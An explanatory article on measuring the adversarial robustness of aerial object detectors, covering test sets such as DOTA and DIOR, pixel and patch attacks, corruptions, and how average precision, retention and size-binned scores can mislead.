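# Measuring the Adversarial Robustness of Aerial Object Detectors

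## What a robustness score for an aerial detector is made of

An aerial object detector is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that locates and labels objects in images taken from above by a drone, an aircraft or a satellite. Such programs count vehicles in car parks and find ships in harbours and aircraft on runways. A detector is robust if it still finds those objects after fog, sensor noise or an attacker has changed the image. Researchers measure robustness by scoring the detector on altered images, and they often compare the result with its score on clean ones.

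### Boxes, classes and confidences

A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "ship" or "small vehicle" and a confidence between 0 and 1. Many detectors also compute an objectness score, which estimates whether a box contains any object. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains this score, though not specifically for aerial images. The network usually proposes several boxes for the same ship. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps the most confident one and deletes any other that overlaps it too much. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

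In ground-level photographs, gravity keeps most things upright, and a box with sides parallel to the image edges fits them well enough. In aerial images, a lorry can point in any direction. Suppose two lorries, each 40 pixels long and 10 wide, are parked side by side at 45 degrees with their centre lines 12 pixels apart. The upright box round each lorry has sides of about 35 pixels and about three times the lorry's area, and the two boxes have an IoU of about 0.41. *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2021) sets the NMS limit for upright boxes at 0.3, so even if a detector found both lorries perfectly, NMS would discard one of the boxes. Rotated boxes round the same lorries do not overlap, so NMS would keep both.

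*DOTA* (Xia, Bai and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the most widely used aerial test sets, in which annotators enclosed each object in a four-cornered shape that can point in any direction.

### How images from above differ

Objects in aerial images tend to be small. Ding and colleagues call an object small if its upright box is 10 to 50 pixels high. Such objects make up 14% of the objects in PASCAL VOC and 43% of those in MS COCO, two standard collections of ground-level photographs, but 77% of those in the enlarged 2021 version of DOTA. An object's size in pixels depends on how much ground each pixel covers. The 2021 version of DOTA includes airborne images at 0.1 metres per pixel and satellite images at 0.81 metres per pixel, so a car 4.5 metres long measures 45 pixels in the airborne images and five or six in the satellite images.

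Objects are also crowded together in some images and sparse in others. Xia and colleagues describe images of about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels that contain 1,900 objects, and images with sixteen times the area that contain only a handful. Objects cover only 1.6% of the pixels in the 2021 version, which leaves a lot of background where a detector can raise false alarms.

Satellite pictures in the 2021 version of DOTA usually measure about 29,200 by 27,620 pixels, far more than a graphics card can process at once, and shrinking them would erase the small objects. Ding and colleagues cut each image into tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, starting a new tile every 824 pixels. Adjacent tiles therefore overlap by 200 pixels, so any object shorter than that appears whole in at least one tile. This works out to about 1,200 tiles for each satellite picture. Earlier work on DOTA started a new tile every 512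 pixels, which would yield about 3,000.

### The main test sets

Much of the work uses three datasets, DOTA, DIOR and VisDrone. DOTA has three versions. Version 1.5 has the same images as v1.0, but Ding and colleagues added labels for objects under 10 pixels and a class for container cranes, which more than doubled the number of labelled objects. DIOR's images are 800 by 800 pixels, at 0.5 to 30 metres per pixel, according to *Generalization-Enhanced Few-Shot Object Detection in Remote Sensing* (2025). Its boxes are upright. DIOR-R, which *RingMoE* (2025) uses alongside DIOR, has the same images with rotated boxes. VisDrone contains drone pictures of 14 Chinese cities, and its classes are people, bicycles and road vehicles. In *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2020) name the extremely small scale of the objects as one of its hardest features.

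| Test set | Images | Labelled objects | Classes | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA-v1.0 | 2,806 | 188,282 | 15 | rotated |
| DOTA-v1.5 | 2,806 | 402,089 | 16 | rotated |
| DOTA-v2.0 | 11,268 | 1,793,658 | 18 | rotated |
| DIOR | 23,463 | 192,472 | 20 | upright |
| VisDrone (still images) | 10,209 | about 542,000 | 10 | upright |

Ding and colleagues list different object counts, with 190,288 for DIOR and 54,200 for VisDrone. The VisDrone figure looks like a mistake, since Zhu and colleagues give 54,200 as the average per class, and there are ten classes. Zhu and colleagues' headline figure of 2.5 million boxes includes video frames.

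### Pixel changes, patches and corruptions

Testers disturb images in three ways: with faint changes to every pixel, with visible patches, and with the ordinary defects that researchers call corruptions.

For the faint changes, the attacker solves an optimisation problem. Let x be the image, y the correct boxes and classes, Θ the detector's weights, and L the loss, the quantity that training pushes down. Nguyen and colleagues break the loss into penalties for a wrong class, for wrong objectness and for a misplaced box. The attacker looks for the change δ that pushes it up as far as possible:

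maximise L(x + δ, y; Θ) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 allows a pixel value of 100 to change to anything between 92 and 108, a difference people rarely notice. Chen and Chu (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*, write the constraint in a more general form that can also cap the total change across the image. Attackers usually solve the problem with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps while staying within the budget. They can also target one part of the loss, such as objectness. Lowering objectness makes the detector miss real objects, and raising it makes the detector report many objects that do not exist.

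The attacker needs the detector's weights to work out which way to change each pixel. An attack computed on the tested detector is a white-box attack. An attacker without the weights can compute the change on a stand-in detector and apply it to the target, hoping that the two share weaknesses. This is a transfer attack. Nguyen and colleagues describe a stronger variant that computes one change against several stand-ins at once. A detector may score well under a transfer attack because it is robust or because the stand-in resembles it too little.

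Adversarial training is a common defence in which the developer repeatedly attacks the images during training and teaches the model the correct boxes for the attacked versions. The resulting detector tends to resist the kind of attack used in training better than other kinds, so a tester who reuses that attack will get a score that overstates the detector's overall robustness.

A patch attack can change pixels by any amount, but only within a limited area. The attacker designs a conspicuous pattern, prints it, and lays it on a vehicle's roof or on the ground nearby. In *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) distinguish digital attacks, which alter the image file after capture, from physical attacks, which alter the scene or the imaging process beforehand. They explain that faint changes across a whole image lose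 their effect in the physical world because a camera does not pick them up. A printed patch can work there, though Chen and Chu report that, for military targets, a larger patch hides its target better but is easier to spot. In many patch tests, however, researchers only paste the pattern into existing images on a computer.

Corruptions are forms of image degradation that involve no attacker. In *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*, He, Ding and colleagues (2023) applied 19 corruptions from a benchmark for ground-level photographs to aerial images, each at five severities. These included sensor noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression. In a separate set they added clouds, which seldom block the view in ground-level photographs. They chose corruptions over deliberate attacks because corruptions are more common in real images.

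A detector that does well against one kind of disturbance may do badly against another. Mei and colleagues ranked detectors on DOTA under natural disturbances and adversarial patches. YOLOv5, a fast one-stage detector, came first on clean images and under six of seven natural disturbances, including fog, rain and snow. With adversarial patches placed outside the targets, it dropped out of the top five, and Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, came first. Any claim that a detector is robust should therefore specify the disturbance.

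### From image to score

DOTA-C, the benchmark by He and colleagues, is a convenient example of how a robustness score is produced. Every step involves a choice that can change the score.

They began with the 937 test images of DOTA-v1.0 and trained on the other 1,869. The version matters a good deal because v1.0 labels 48,891 small vehicles and v1.5 labels 242,276 on the same images, so a detector that cannot see cars under 10 pixels is penalised for it only on v1.5. The split matters too, because the organisers withhold the test labels and score submissions on a server. A white-box attacker needs labels to compute the loss, so an outside tester must either use the validation images, which many developers (including He and colleagues) have already trained on, or treat the detector's own clean predictions as correct.

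The score also depends on the disturbance and on whether it is applied before or after the image is cut into tiles. He et al. corrupted each full image and then cut it into tiles. If a tester attacks each tile separately instead, the strips shared by neighbouring tiles receive two unrelated changes, so no single altered photograph could produce the resulting set of tiles. With tiles of 1,024 pixels starting every 824, about 43% of the pixels in a large image lie in more than one tile.

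Tile settings vary as well. He and colleagues used an overlap of 200 pixels, as did *Visual Instruction Pretraining for Domain-Specific Foundation Models* (2025) on DOTA-v2.0, while *RelationRS* (2021) used 500 on DOTA-v1.0. For DIOR, the 2025 paper did no tiling and enlarged the images from 800 to 1,024 pixels a side, which stretches a 20-pixel car to nearly 26 pixels before detection.

A detector's name does not fully specify the model being tested. RoI Transformer, one of the eleven detectors in the study, can use different backbones, the networks that extract visual features. When He and colleagues replaced the usual ResNet50 with ConvNeXt-T, a newer network of similar size, the clean score fell from 76.1 to 75.0 and the average score under corruption rose from 39.9 to 47.8.

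The tester then maps the boxes from all tiles back onto the full image, removes duplicates with NMS and compares the remaining boxes with the labels. In DOTA-C, a detection counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a labelled object. DOTA's website, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Challenges for Object Detection in Aerial Images*, treats rotated and upright boxes as separate tasks, and a score on one is a poor guide to the score on the other. VisDrone's organisers average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is much stricter. At their 2018 challenge, the detector DPNet scored 54.6 at the 0.5 threshold and 30.9 on the average. HAL-Retina-Net scored lower at 0.5, with 46.2, but higher on the average, with 31.9.

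The tester computes average precision (AP) for each class from the matches, then takes the mean over the classes. AP combines how many of the detector's boxes are right with how many of the objects it finds. In DOTA-C, the tester repeats this calculation 95 times per detector, once for each corruption at each severity. The mean of the 95 results is the mean performance under corruption (mPC), and dividing it by the clean score gives the relative performance (rPC).

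RoI Transformer with its usual backbone has an mPC of 39.9 and an rPC of 52.5%. Oriented R-CNN has a slightly lower clean score, 75.7, but a slightly higher mPC and rPC, at 40.7 and 53.7%. These gaps are small compared with the differences between the corruptions that mPC averages over. RoI Transformer scores 63.5 under changed brightness and 14.7 under zoom blur. Dropping zoom blur from the list, which is reasonable because satellite cameras do not zoom during an exposure, raises every detector's mPC.

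### Who relies on the figures

Chen and Chu list defence, agriculture, mining and mapping among the uses of aerial detection, and consider it indispensable for intelligence gathering, surveillance and reconnaissance. Ding and colleagues add emergency rescue and disaster relief, and Zhu and colleagues add drone searches for missing people. These users need different robustness measurements. An armed force buying a target-recognition system has to expect an opponent who covers or decorates vehicles, so patch results matter to it, as does whether that opponent could obtain the model or would have to work from a substitute model.

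A relief agency that maps a flood seldom faces an opponent of that kind, but it does face weather. For such a user, a general corruption average can be too pessimistic. When He and colleagues laid clouds from real satellite pictures over the test images, RoI Transformer kept 79% of its clean score, compared with 52% across the 19 other corruptions.

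## Average precision under attack: how it is computed and what it hides

Most robustness figures for aerial detectors, including those from DOTA-C, are based on average precision (AP). AP summarizes a list of boxes as one number between 0 and 1, which papers often multiply by 100. An attack can lower AP in several ways, and readers cannot tell which from AP alone.

### Computing AP step by step

The tester computes average precision separately for each class. For ships, the tester collects every ship box that the detector produced on the test set and sorts the boxes by confidence. Starting with the most confident, the tester compares each box with the labelled ships in the same image. A box is correct if its IoU with a ship that no earlier box has matched reaches the threshold, often 0.5, and wrong otherwise. A second box on the same ship therefore counts as an error, however well it fits.

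After each box the tester works out two fractions. Precision is the share of the boxes so far that are right, and recall is the share of the labelled ships that the detector has found so far. Suppose the test set contains four ships and the detector returns five boxes:

| Rank | Box | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | wrong | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
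| 3 | right | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | right | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | wrong | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

A plot of precision against recall zigzags, because precision drops at every wrong box and recovers at every right one. Interpolation removes the zigzag. At each level of recall, the tester takes the highest precision that the detector reaches at that recall or any higher one. In the example, this gives a precision of 1 up to a recall of 0.25, and 0.75 from there up to a recall of 0.75. The detector never finds the fourth ship, so precision is 0 for the rest. AP is the area under this staircase:

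AP = 0.25 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.625

Many evaluation programs approximate the area by averaging the precision at equally spaced levels of recall. PASCAL VOC originally used 11 levels, which would give 0.614 here, and COCO uses 101, which would give 0.629. The number of levels can thus change a score by more than a point.

mAP, the mean of AP over classes, weights every class equally, however many objects it contains. In the aerial dataset DOTA-v1.5, small vehicles make up about 60% of the labelled objects but are only one of 16 classes. An attack that reduced the AP for small vehicles from 0.80 to 0 and left the other classes unchanged would lower mAP by only 5 points.

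### The same low score from different failures

Suppose an attack makes the detector miss the ships it had found at ranks 3 and 4. The list now has one correct detection followed by two wrong ones. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.25 and 0 afterwards, so AP falls to 0.25.

Another attack leaves all five boxes in place and adds three false ones with higher confidence than any of them. The three correct boxes move down to ranks 4, 6 and 7, where precision is 1/4, 2/6 and 3/7. Interpolation raises precision to 3/7 at every recall up to 0.75, so AP is 0.75 × 3/7, or 0.32.

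The two scores are close, but the detector behaves very differently under the two attacks. After the first, it finds one of the four ships. After the second, it finds three, but five of its eight boxes are wrong. The first outcome is far worse for someone searching for a missing boat, who can check and discard false alarms, but the second may be worse for an automatic system that sends a patrol to every detection.

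The position of the false boxes matters too, because they lower AP only if they rank above at least one correct box. If the attacker had added them at the bottom of the list, AP would have stayed at 0.625, even with a hundred of them.

Experiments on ground-level photographs show the same ambiguity. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, attacked YOLOv3 on PASCAL VOC with a budget of about 8/255. Its clean mAP was 83.4. An attack designed to make objects vanish reduced it to 0.3, one designed to fabricate objects reduced it to 0.25, and two versions of a mislabelling attack reduced it to 3.2 and 2.8. These attacks are hard to tell apart by mAP alone, but their box counts differ. The vanishing attack removed most of the boxes, the fabrication attack multiplied them, and the mislabelling attacks left almost as many as on the clean images.

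### AP50 and AP50:95 under attack

AP50 is the score at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and AP50:95 is the stricter average over ten thresholds that VisDrone's organisers use. An attack that moves boxes without removing them can lower AP50:95 while leaving AP50 unchanged. If a detector finds every object perfectly and an attack shifts each box sideways by a fifth of its width, the IoU falls to 0.8/1.2, about 0.67. AP50 stays at 100, but AP50:95 falls to 40 because the boxes pass only the four lowest thresholds, 0.50 to 0.65.

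Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, provide measurements on COCO's ground-level photographs. They ran PGD with a budget of 4/255, maximising either the class part of the detector's loss or the part for the position of the box. Their adversarially trained Faster R-CNN scored as follows, with AP75 standing for AP at an IoU of 0.75:

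| Images | AP50 | AP75 | AP50:95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 49.3 | 31.6 | 29.9 |
| Attack on the class loss | 25.5 | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| Attack on the box loss | 40.5 | 17.0 | 19.7 |

The class attack roughly halves all three scores. Under the box attack, the detector keeps 82% of its clean AP50, but at the stricter IoU threshold of 0.75 the box attack is nearly as damaging as the class attack. Reporting only AP50 would therefore understate the damage from attacks on box position.

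The choice of metric can also change how detectors rank. Under an attack that combined both parts of the loss, Faster R-CNN scored higher than DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, on AP50 (29.3 to 27.4) but lower on AP50:95 (15.1 to 15.9). Li and colleagues concentrate on AP50 because they regard it as more practical. That is reasonable for counting cars in a car park, where a rough box is enough, but less so for estimating a ship's length from its box.

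Papers do not always make clear which score they report. Nguyen and colleagues define mAP as an average over IoU thresholds, but the clean mAP of 58.1 they list for a Faster R-CNN on COCO looks like an AP50. Li and colleagues' Faster R-CNN, which was trained normally, scored 62.2 on AP50 and 40.5 on AP50:95.

### AP under attack, points lost and retention

Researchers summarise the effect of an attack as AP under attack, the points lost (clean AP minus AP under attack), or the retention (AP under attack divided by clean AP). The percentage drop in mAP that Nguyen and colleagues use is 100% minus the retention, and the rPC used in corruption benchmarks is also a retention.

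The three can disagree completely. Li and colleagues adversarially trained several detectors on COCO. Some started from an ordinary backbone and others from a robust one, meaning a backbone that had already been through adversarial training on a large collection of labelled photographs. FCOS is a one-stage detector. Points lost and retention in this table follow from their AP50 figures under the class attack:

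| Detector | Clean AP50 | AP50 under attack | Points lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, robust backbone | 49.3 | 25.5 | 23.8 | 51.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary backbone | 41.2 | 18.6 | 22.6 | 45.1% |
| FCOS, robust backbone | 46.6 | 25.2 | 21.4 | 54.1% |

Faster R-CNN with the robust backbone ranks first on AP under attack, second on retention and last on points lost. It loses more points than the same detector with the ordinary backbone, even though that version has lower AP on both clean and attacked images. The lower a detector's clean AP, the fewer points it can lose, down to zero for a detector that finds nothing.

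Retention only partly corrects for this. On PASCAL VOC, Li and colleagues varied how many times a fast form of adversarial training reuses each batch of images. Going from four times to six lowered Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 from 69.7 to 64.7 and its AP50 under the class attack from 32.2 to 31.1. Although both scores fell, the points lost to the attack also fell, from 37.5 to 33.6, and retention rose from 46.2% to 48.1%.

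Nguyen and colleagues describe a more careful correction, first used for image classifiers. The tester fits a curve across many models that predicts the score under attack from the clean score, then measures how far each model lies above or below the curve. They call this distance effective robustness. The method requires scores for many detectors under the same attack, which most papers do not have. If a paper reports both clean AP and AP under attack, readers can at least calculate the points lost and the retention themselves.

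### Attack success rates

Since mAP combines different failures in one number, Chow and colleagues also define a success rate for each of three kinds of attack. The baseline for each rate is the set of boxes that the detector produced on the clean image, whether or not they were correct.

For a vanishing attack, the success rate is the share of boxes detected on the clean image that have no sufficiently overlapping box on the attacked image. In the example with the four ships, the attack that removed two of the five clean boxes would score 40%, even though it hid two of the three ships the detector had found, because the clean boxes also included two false detections. The formula does not include class, so a ship that the detector now calls a harbour still counts as detected. New false alarms do not affect the score either.

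For a fabrication attack, the success rate is the share of images on which the detector returns more boxes under attack than on the clean image. One extra box counts as much as a thousand, even on an aerial tile with several hundred vehicles. An attack that hid ten vehicles and created nine false ones would not count as a success, because the total number of boxes would fall. The extra box could also be correct, marking a real object that the detector had missed on the clean image.

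For a mislabelling attack, the success rate is the share of clean boxes that a box with the attacker's chosen label overlaps after the attack. Any other wrong label counts as a failure, so Chow and colleagues added a misdetection rate that accepts any wrong label. When the attacker aimed for the label the detector considered least likely, the success rate stayed below 80%, while the misdetection rate was close to 100% for all five detectors on PASCAL VOC. An operator who needs the right label would care about the misdetection rate.

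In aerial work, *ColorFD* (2026) uses a success rate as its main measure of whether individual aircraft in DIOR images go undetected, and adds AP50 to measure the overall damage. Reporting both makes sense because an attack that hides a few chosen aircraft may barely change AP50 on a large test set. Nguyen and colleagues left success rates out of their comparison of attacks because the definition of success varies with each paper's aim.

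### Which errors make up the loss

Li and colleagues went further than counting boxes and split the lost AP into types of error, using an analysis tool that comes with COCO. The tool draws the precision-recall curve at a strict IoU threshold, then redraws it as it relaxes the rules one at a time. It lowers the IoU threshold, stops penalizing badly placed boxes, then confusion with similar classes, then confusion with any class, and finally removes false alarms on the background. The remaining gap to a perfect score comes from missed objects. The area that each step adds is the AP lost to that type of error.

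For all three detectors examined (Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR), the attack on the class loss mainly caused missed objects and false alarms on the background. Confusion between classes mattered less. A detector's class scores also have to separate objects from background, so raising the class loss can make the detector mistake an object for background or background for an object.

The breakdown covers only the class attack, and the AP75 figures above suggest that the box attack would add many more badly placed boxes. The order in which the tool removes errors also affects how much of the loss is attributed to each type. The images are ground-level photographs, so the mix of errors may differ in aerial images.

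*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) gives a simpler breakdown for overhead radar. It tests patches against detectors for synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radar echoes. Besides mAP, it reports the share of labelled objects the detector misses and the number of false alarms per image. Under the paper's own patch, YOLOv5-M missed 41.3% of the objects and raised 1.02 false alarms per image, compared with 30.4% and 0.67 under an older patch attack, AdvPatch. The new patch therefore caused more of both errors, which a drop in mAP could not have shown.

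### What an operator sees at one threshold

AP covers the whole ranked list of detections, including boxes with very low confidence. An operator's software shows only boxes above a fixed confidence threshold. The default for Faster R-CNN is 0.70, according to Chow and colleagues, and YOLO detectors commonly use 0.25.

Suppose the five boxes in the ship example have confidences of 0.95, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the threshold is 0.5. The operator sees four boxes, three of them correct. An attack then halves every confidence in the test set. The order of the boxes doesn't change, so AP is still 0.625, but the highest confidence is now 0.475 and the operator sees no boxes. If the attack affects only some of the images, AP falls, because the weakened boxes rank below false boxes from the unaffected images.

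Some researchers measure confidence directly for this reason. *ARMOR* (2026), which proposes a defence against patches that hide cars from aerial detectors, uses the average confidence on all labelled cars as its main metric and adds AP where false alarms matter. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) measures how far a patch lowers the objectness score, because thresholds, NMS and shifts in box position can all affect mAP. It also reports mAP to check that the lower objectness harms detection.

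An operator cannot tell from the average confidence how many cars the detector no longer shows. With a threshold of 0.5, a car whose confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.65 stays on the screen, while one whose confidence drops from 0.55 to 0.45 disappears, even though the second drop is only a third as large.

Teli and Oh (2021), in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, instead counted the detections that still scored above a threshold of 0.7. They added the same pattern of pixel changes to many ground-level COCO photographs and used two measures from earlier work. The image-level blind degree is the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object. The instance-level blind degree is the average number of objects it finds per image. Despite their names, both measures fall as the detector finds fewer objects.

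The two measures can rank classes differently. As Teli and Oh optimised the pattern for more rounds, stop signs ranked second out of five classes for resilience on the image-level measure and fourth on the instance-level one. The image-level measure would be nearly useless for crowded aerial scenes, because an image with 1,900 objects would count as a success for the detector even if it lost 1,899 of them. Neither measure accounts for whether a surviving box is correct.

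Teli and Oh also kept only images in which the detector had found at least one object of the class before the attack. Otherwise, they argue, the detector's ordinary mistakes would count as successes for the attacker. The drawback is that each detector has its own set of test images.

### Output that looks normal

Counting the boxes above a threshold works as a warning signal only if the count falls when accuracy does. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, found a detector whose box count does not fall with accuracy. They compared four spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses so that they can run on low-power chips, with the conventional detectors from which they derive. They attacked 1,000 ground-level photographs from COCO, using ten steps of PGD to lower the detector's confidences.

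One of the four, EMS-YOLO, kept 71% of its boxes at a budget of 8/255 while its AP50 fell from 0.528 to 0.042. In an example image, the detector found five objects before the attack and returned five boxes afterwards, all in places with no object. Kang and Baek measure the mismatch by subtracting the percentage of boxes lost from the percentage of AP50 lost. A value near zero means the two fall by about the same percentage.

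| Detector | Budget | Boxes lost | AP50 lost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMS-YOLO | 2/255 | 75.4% | 59.1% | −16.3 |
| EMS-YOLO | 4/255 | 72.2% | 81.0% | +8.8 |
| EMS-YOLO | 8/255 | 29.0% | 92.0% | +63.0 |
| SpikeYOLO | 8/255 | 85.6% | 91.1% | +5.5 |
| YOLOv3-tiny (conventional) | 8/255 | 99.6% | 95.9% | −3.7 |

The box count includes only boxes above a confidence of 0.25, but AP50 is computed from all boxes above 0.001. This probably explains the negative value at 2/255, where the operator no longer saw three quarters of the boxes but AP50 was still about 41% of its clean value. Many correct boxes may have remained at confidences between 0.001 and 0.25, where they still count toward AP.

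The large mismatch at 8/255 shrank under stronger attacks, to +5.6 with 100 steps and to +0.4 with a version of PGD that adapts its step size, which removed 89% of the boxes. Kang and Baek conclude that the weakest attack was the most dangerous, since a monitor that counts boxes would detect the others. They acknowledge that the finding rests on a single model, because the other three spiking detectors mostly just lost their boxes. They suspect the cause is the kind of arithmetic that low-power chips require, but have not established this.

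Two metrics share the name "detection rate reduction", which can hide how badly a detector has failed. Kang and Baek's version counts all the boxes that disappear, and for EMS-YOLO it is 29%. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision systems, defines it as the decrease in correctly detected objects. By that definition the figure for EMS-YOLO would be far higher, because nearly all the remaining boxes are wrong. An operator has no labels to show which boxes are wrong, but Kang and Baek found that the false output had lower confidences, smaller boxes and less variety in its classes than normal output. A monitor could track all three, although the severity of the attack's effect varied so much between images that no single alarm threshold would suit them all.

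## Scores broken down by object size

An overall AP mixes objects whose areas can differ a hundredfold, so testers compute AP separately for each size bin, a range of object areas in pixels, to see whether an attack removes small objects first. Most of the evidence comes from ground-level photographs. In those tests, AP under attack is usually a smaller fraction of clean AP for small objects than for large ones, but it often falls by fewer points. In one kind of patch test, small objects are the hardest to hide.

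### The usual bins

COCO's size bins are the most widely used. A small object covers less than 32 by 32 pixels (1,024 in all), a large one covers more than 96 by 96 (9,216), and a medium one lies in between. COCO's evaluation program reports the AP50:95 scores for the three bins as AP-S, AP-M and AP-L.

COCO's annotators traced the outline of every object, and the program uses the area inside that outline. Most aerial test sets have only boxes, so testers use the area of the box, which is larger. A person who fills half of a box 20 pixels wide and 60 high has an outline area of 600 pixels, which counts as small, but a box area of 1,200, which counts as medium.

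COCO's size bins are too coarse for the small objects in aerial images. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 wide covers about 810 pixels at 0.1 metres per pixel and about 12 pixels at 0.81 metres per pixel. COCO counts it as small in both cases, although it is far harder to find in the second. AI-TOD, an aerial test set whose objects average about 13 pixels across, uses finer bins. It measures size as the square root of the area and calls objects of 2 to 8 pixels very tiny, 8 to 16 tiny, 16 to 32 small and 32 to 64 medium. The car is small in the sharper image, at about 28 pixels, and very tiny in the coarser one, at about 3.5.

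"Small" therefore refers to different objects in different papers. Ding and colleagues' range of 10 to 50 pixels in height, for example, includes much of COCO's medium bin.

### What counts inside a bin

To compute AP-S, the program marks larger objects as ignored. If it deleted them from the labels, every correct detection of a larger object would become a false alarm. A detection that matches a small object is correct, whatever the size of its own box. A detection that matches an ignored object is removed from the ranked list and counts as neither right nor wrong. A detection that matches nothing is a false alarm only if the area of its own box is in the small-object range.

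These rules affect what a size breakdown can show about an attack. If an attack fabricates large boxes, AP-L falls and AP-S does not change. But an attack on large objects can also lower AP-S. Suppose an attack shrinks the detector's box around a storage tank 100 pixels across to 30 by 30 pixels. The IoU falls to 0.09, so the detection no longer matches the tank, and because the box's area is now 900 pixels, it counts as a false alarm in the small bin. This can lower AP-S for storage tanks even if the detector still finds every small tank.

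The program also scores only the 100 most confident boxes per class in each image. That is enough for ordinary photographs, but an aerial tile can hold 400 small vehicles. With the default limit, a perfect detector would reach a recall of only 25% on that tile, and an attack that hid 300 of the vehicles would leave the score unchanged. Testers who use COCO's program on aerial images need to raise the limit.

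### How an object moves between bins

An object's size bin depends on the image's ground resolution. A car falls into COCO's small bin when a pixel covers more than about 9 centimetres of ground. A given airliner, 38 metres long with a 36-metre wingspan, is medium in a satellite image at 0.5 metres per pixel, where its box covers about 5,500 pixels, and large in one at 0.3 metres per pixel, where its box covers about 15,000.

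Resizing also matters, because an object may reach the detector at a different size from the one that decides its bin. In their COCO experiments, Li and colleagues resized each photograph so that its shorter side measured 800 pixels, as long as the longer side stayed within 1,333. This enlarges a 640 by 480 photograph by two thirds, so an object 32 pixels across reaches the network at 53 pixels, but COCO's program still bins it by its original size. Aerial tiles often enter the network without enlargement, so a 20-pixel aerial object may be harder to detect than a COCO object of the same nominal size. AP-S on COCO may therefore overstate how well a detector would do on aerial objects in the same bin.

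Detectors in the same comparison can also receive different input sizes. On PASCAL VOC, Li and colleagues used images of 300 by 300 pixels for the one-stage detector SSD and up to 1,000 by 600 for Faster R-CNN. An object 30 pixels across in a 500 by 375 photograph would measure 18 by 24 pixels in SSD's input and 48 by 48 in Faster R-CNN's. Starting from a robust backbone helped Faster R-CNN more than SSD, which Li and colleagues attribute to the higher input resolution.

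If a tester enlarges DIOR's images to 1,024 pixels a side before measuring the objects, those originally between 25 and 32 pixels across move from the small bin to the medium one.

Splitting an image into tiles can change an object's size category. A ship 120 pixels long and 30 wide covers 3,600 pixels and is medium. If only 25 pixels of its length fall inside a tile, that fragment covers 750 pixels, and a tester who crops the labels to fit and scores each tile separately would count it as a small object. Overlapping the tiles does not remove the fragment. If the tester maps the detections back onto the full image before scoring, the ship keeps its true size.

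With upright boxes, an object's heading can change its size bin. A lorry of 40 by 10 pixels is small when it is parallel to the edge of the image, but at 45 degrees its upright box covers about 1,250 pixels, which makes it medium.

### Why small objects are easier to lose

The same error in a box's position lowers the IoU more for small objects than for large ones. If a box 16 pixels wide and high is 4 pixels too far to the side and 4 pixels too low, it overlaps the correct box by 12 by 12 pixels. The two boxes together cover 16² + 16² − 12² = 368 pixels, so the IoU is 144/368, or 0.39, and the detection fails even at the lenient threshold of 0.5. A 64-pixel box with the same shift has an IoU of 0.78.

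| Width of a square box | IoU after a 4-pixel shift both ways | Thresholds passed, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 0.14 | 0 |
| 16 pixels | 0.39 | 0 |
| 32 pixels | 0.62 | 3 |
| 64 pixels | 0.78 | 6 |
| 128 pixels | 0.88 | 8 |

Only the ratio of the shift to the width matters. If r is that ratio, the boxes share a fraction s = (1 − r)² of each box's area, and

IoU = s / (2 − s)

The IoU stays at 0.5 or above as long as s is at least 2/3, so r can be at most about 0.18. At that limit, a 16-pixel box shifts by just under 3 pixels both horizontally and vertically, and a 64-pixel box by almost 12.

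Attacks move predicted boxes even when they target only classification. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang (2019) attacked an ordinary detector with a single step at a budget of 8/255. Attacking only the classification loss also lowered the average IoU of the predicted boxes, and attacking only the localization loss also worsened classification. They attribute this to the two tasks sharing most of the network. These results come from ground-level images.

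The 4-pixel example assumes that the disturbance moves large and small boxes by the same number of pixels, but attacks on the loss don't necessarily do that. Li and colleagues' attack on box position left their adversarially trained Faster R-CNN with 65% of its clean AP-S, 66% of its AP-M and 68% of its AP-L. Equal shifts in pixels would have hurt small objects far more than large ones. This is probably because Faster R-CNN predicts the correction to each box as a fraction of the size of a starting box, so the same error in the network's output moves a large box further. FCOS, which does not use starting boxes, kept 85%, 90% and 89%. Only DN-DETR showed a wide gap, with 66% for small objects and 84% for large ones. The example fits disturbances whose effect is fixed in pixels, such as motion blur, better than attacks on the loss.

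A small object may also give the detector fewer chances to recover. In *Category-wise Attack*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020) attacked CenterNet, which produces a coarse map of each class and looks for likely object centres. When they attacked only the points that had triggered a detection, CenterNet often found the same object again from a neighbouring point, with a box close to the original. In other cases it found new centres in the upper and lower halves of a person, so they had to attack these potential points as well. One point on CenterNet's map usually stands for 4 by 4 image pixels, so an object 64 pixels across covers 256 points and one 16 pixels across covers only 16. An attacker therefore seems to have less to suppress on the smaller object, although Liao and colleagues did not test this by size.

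### Opposite claims from one table

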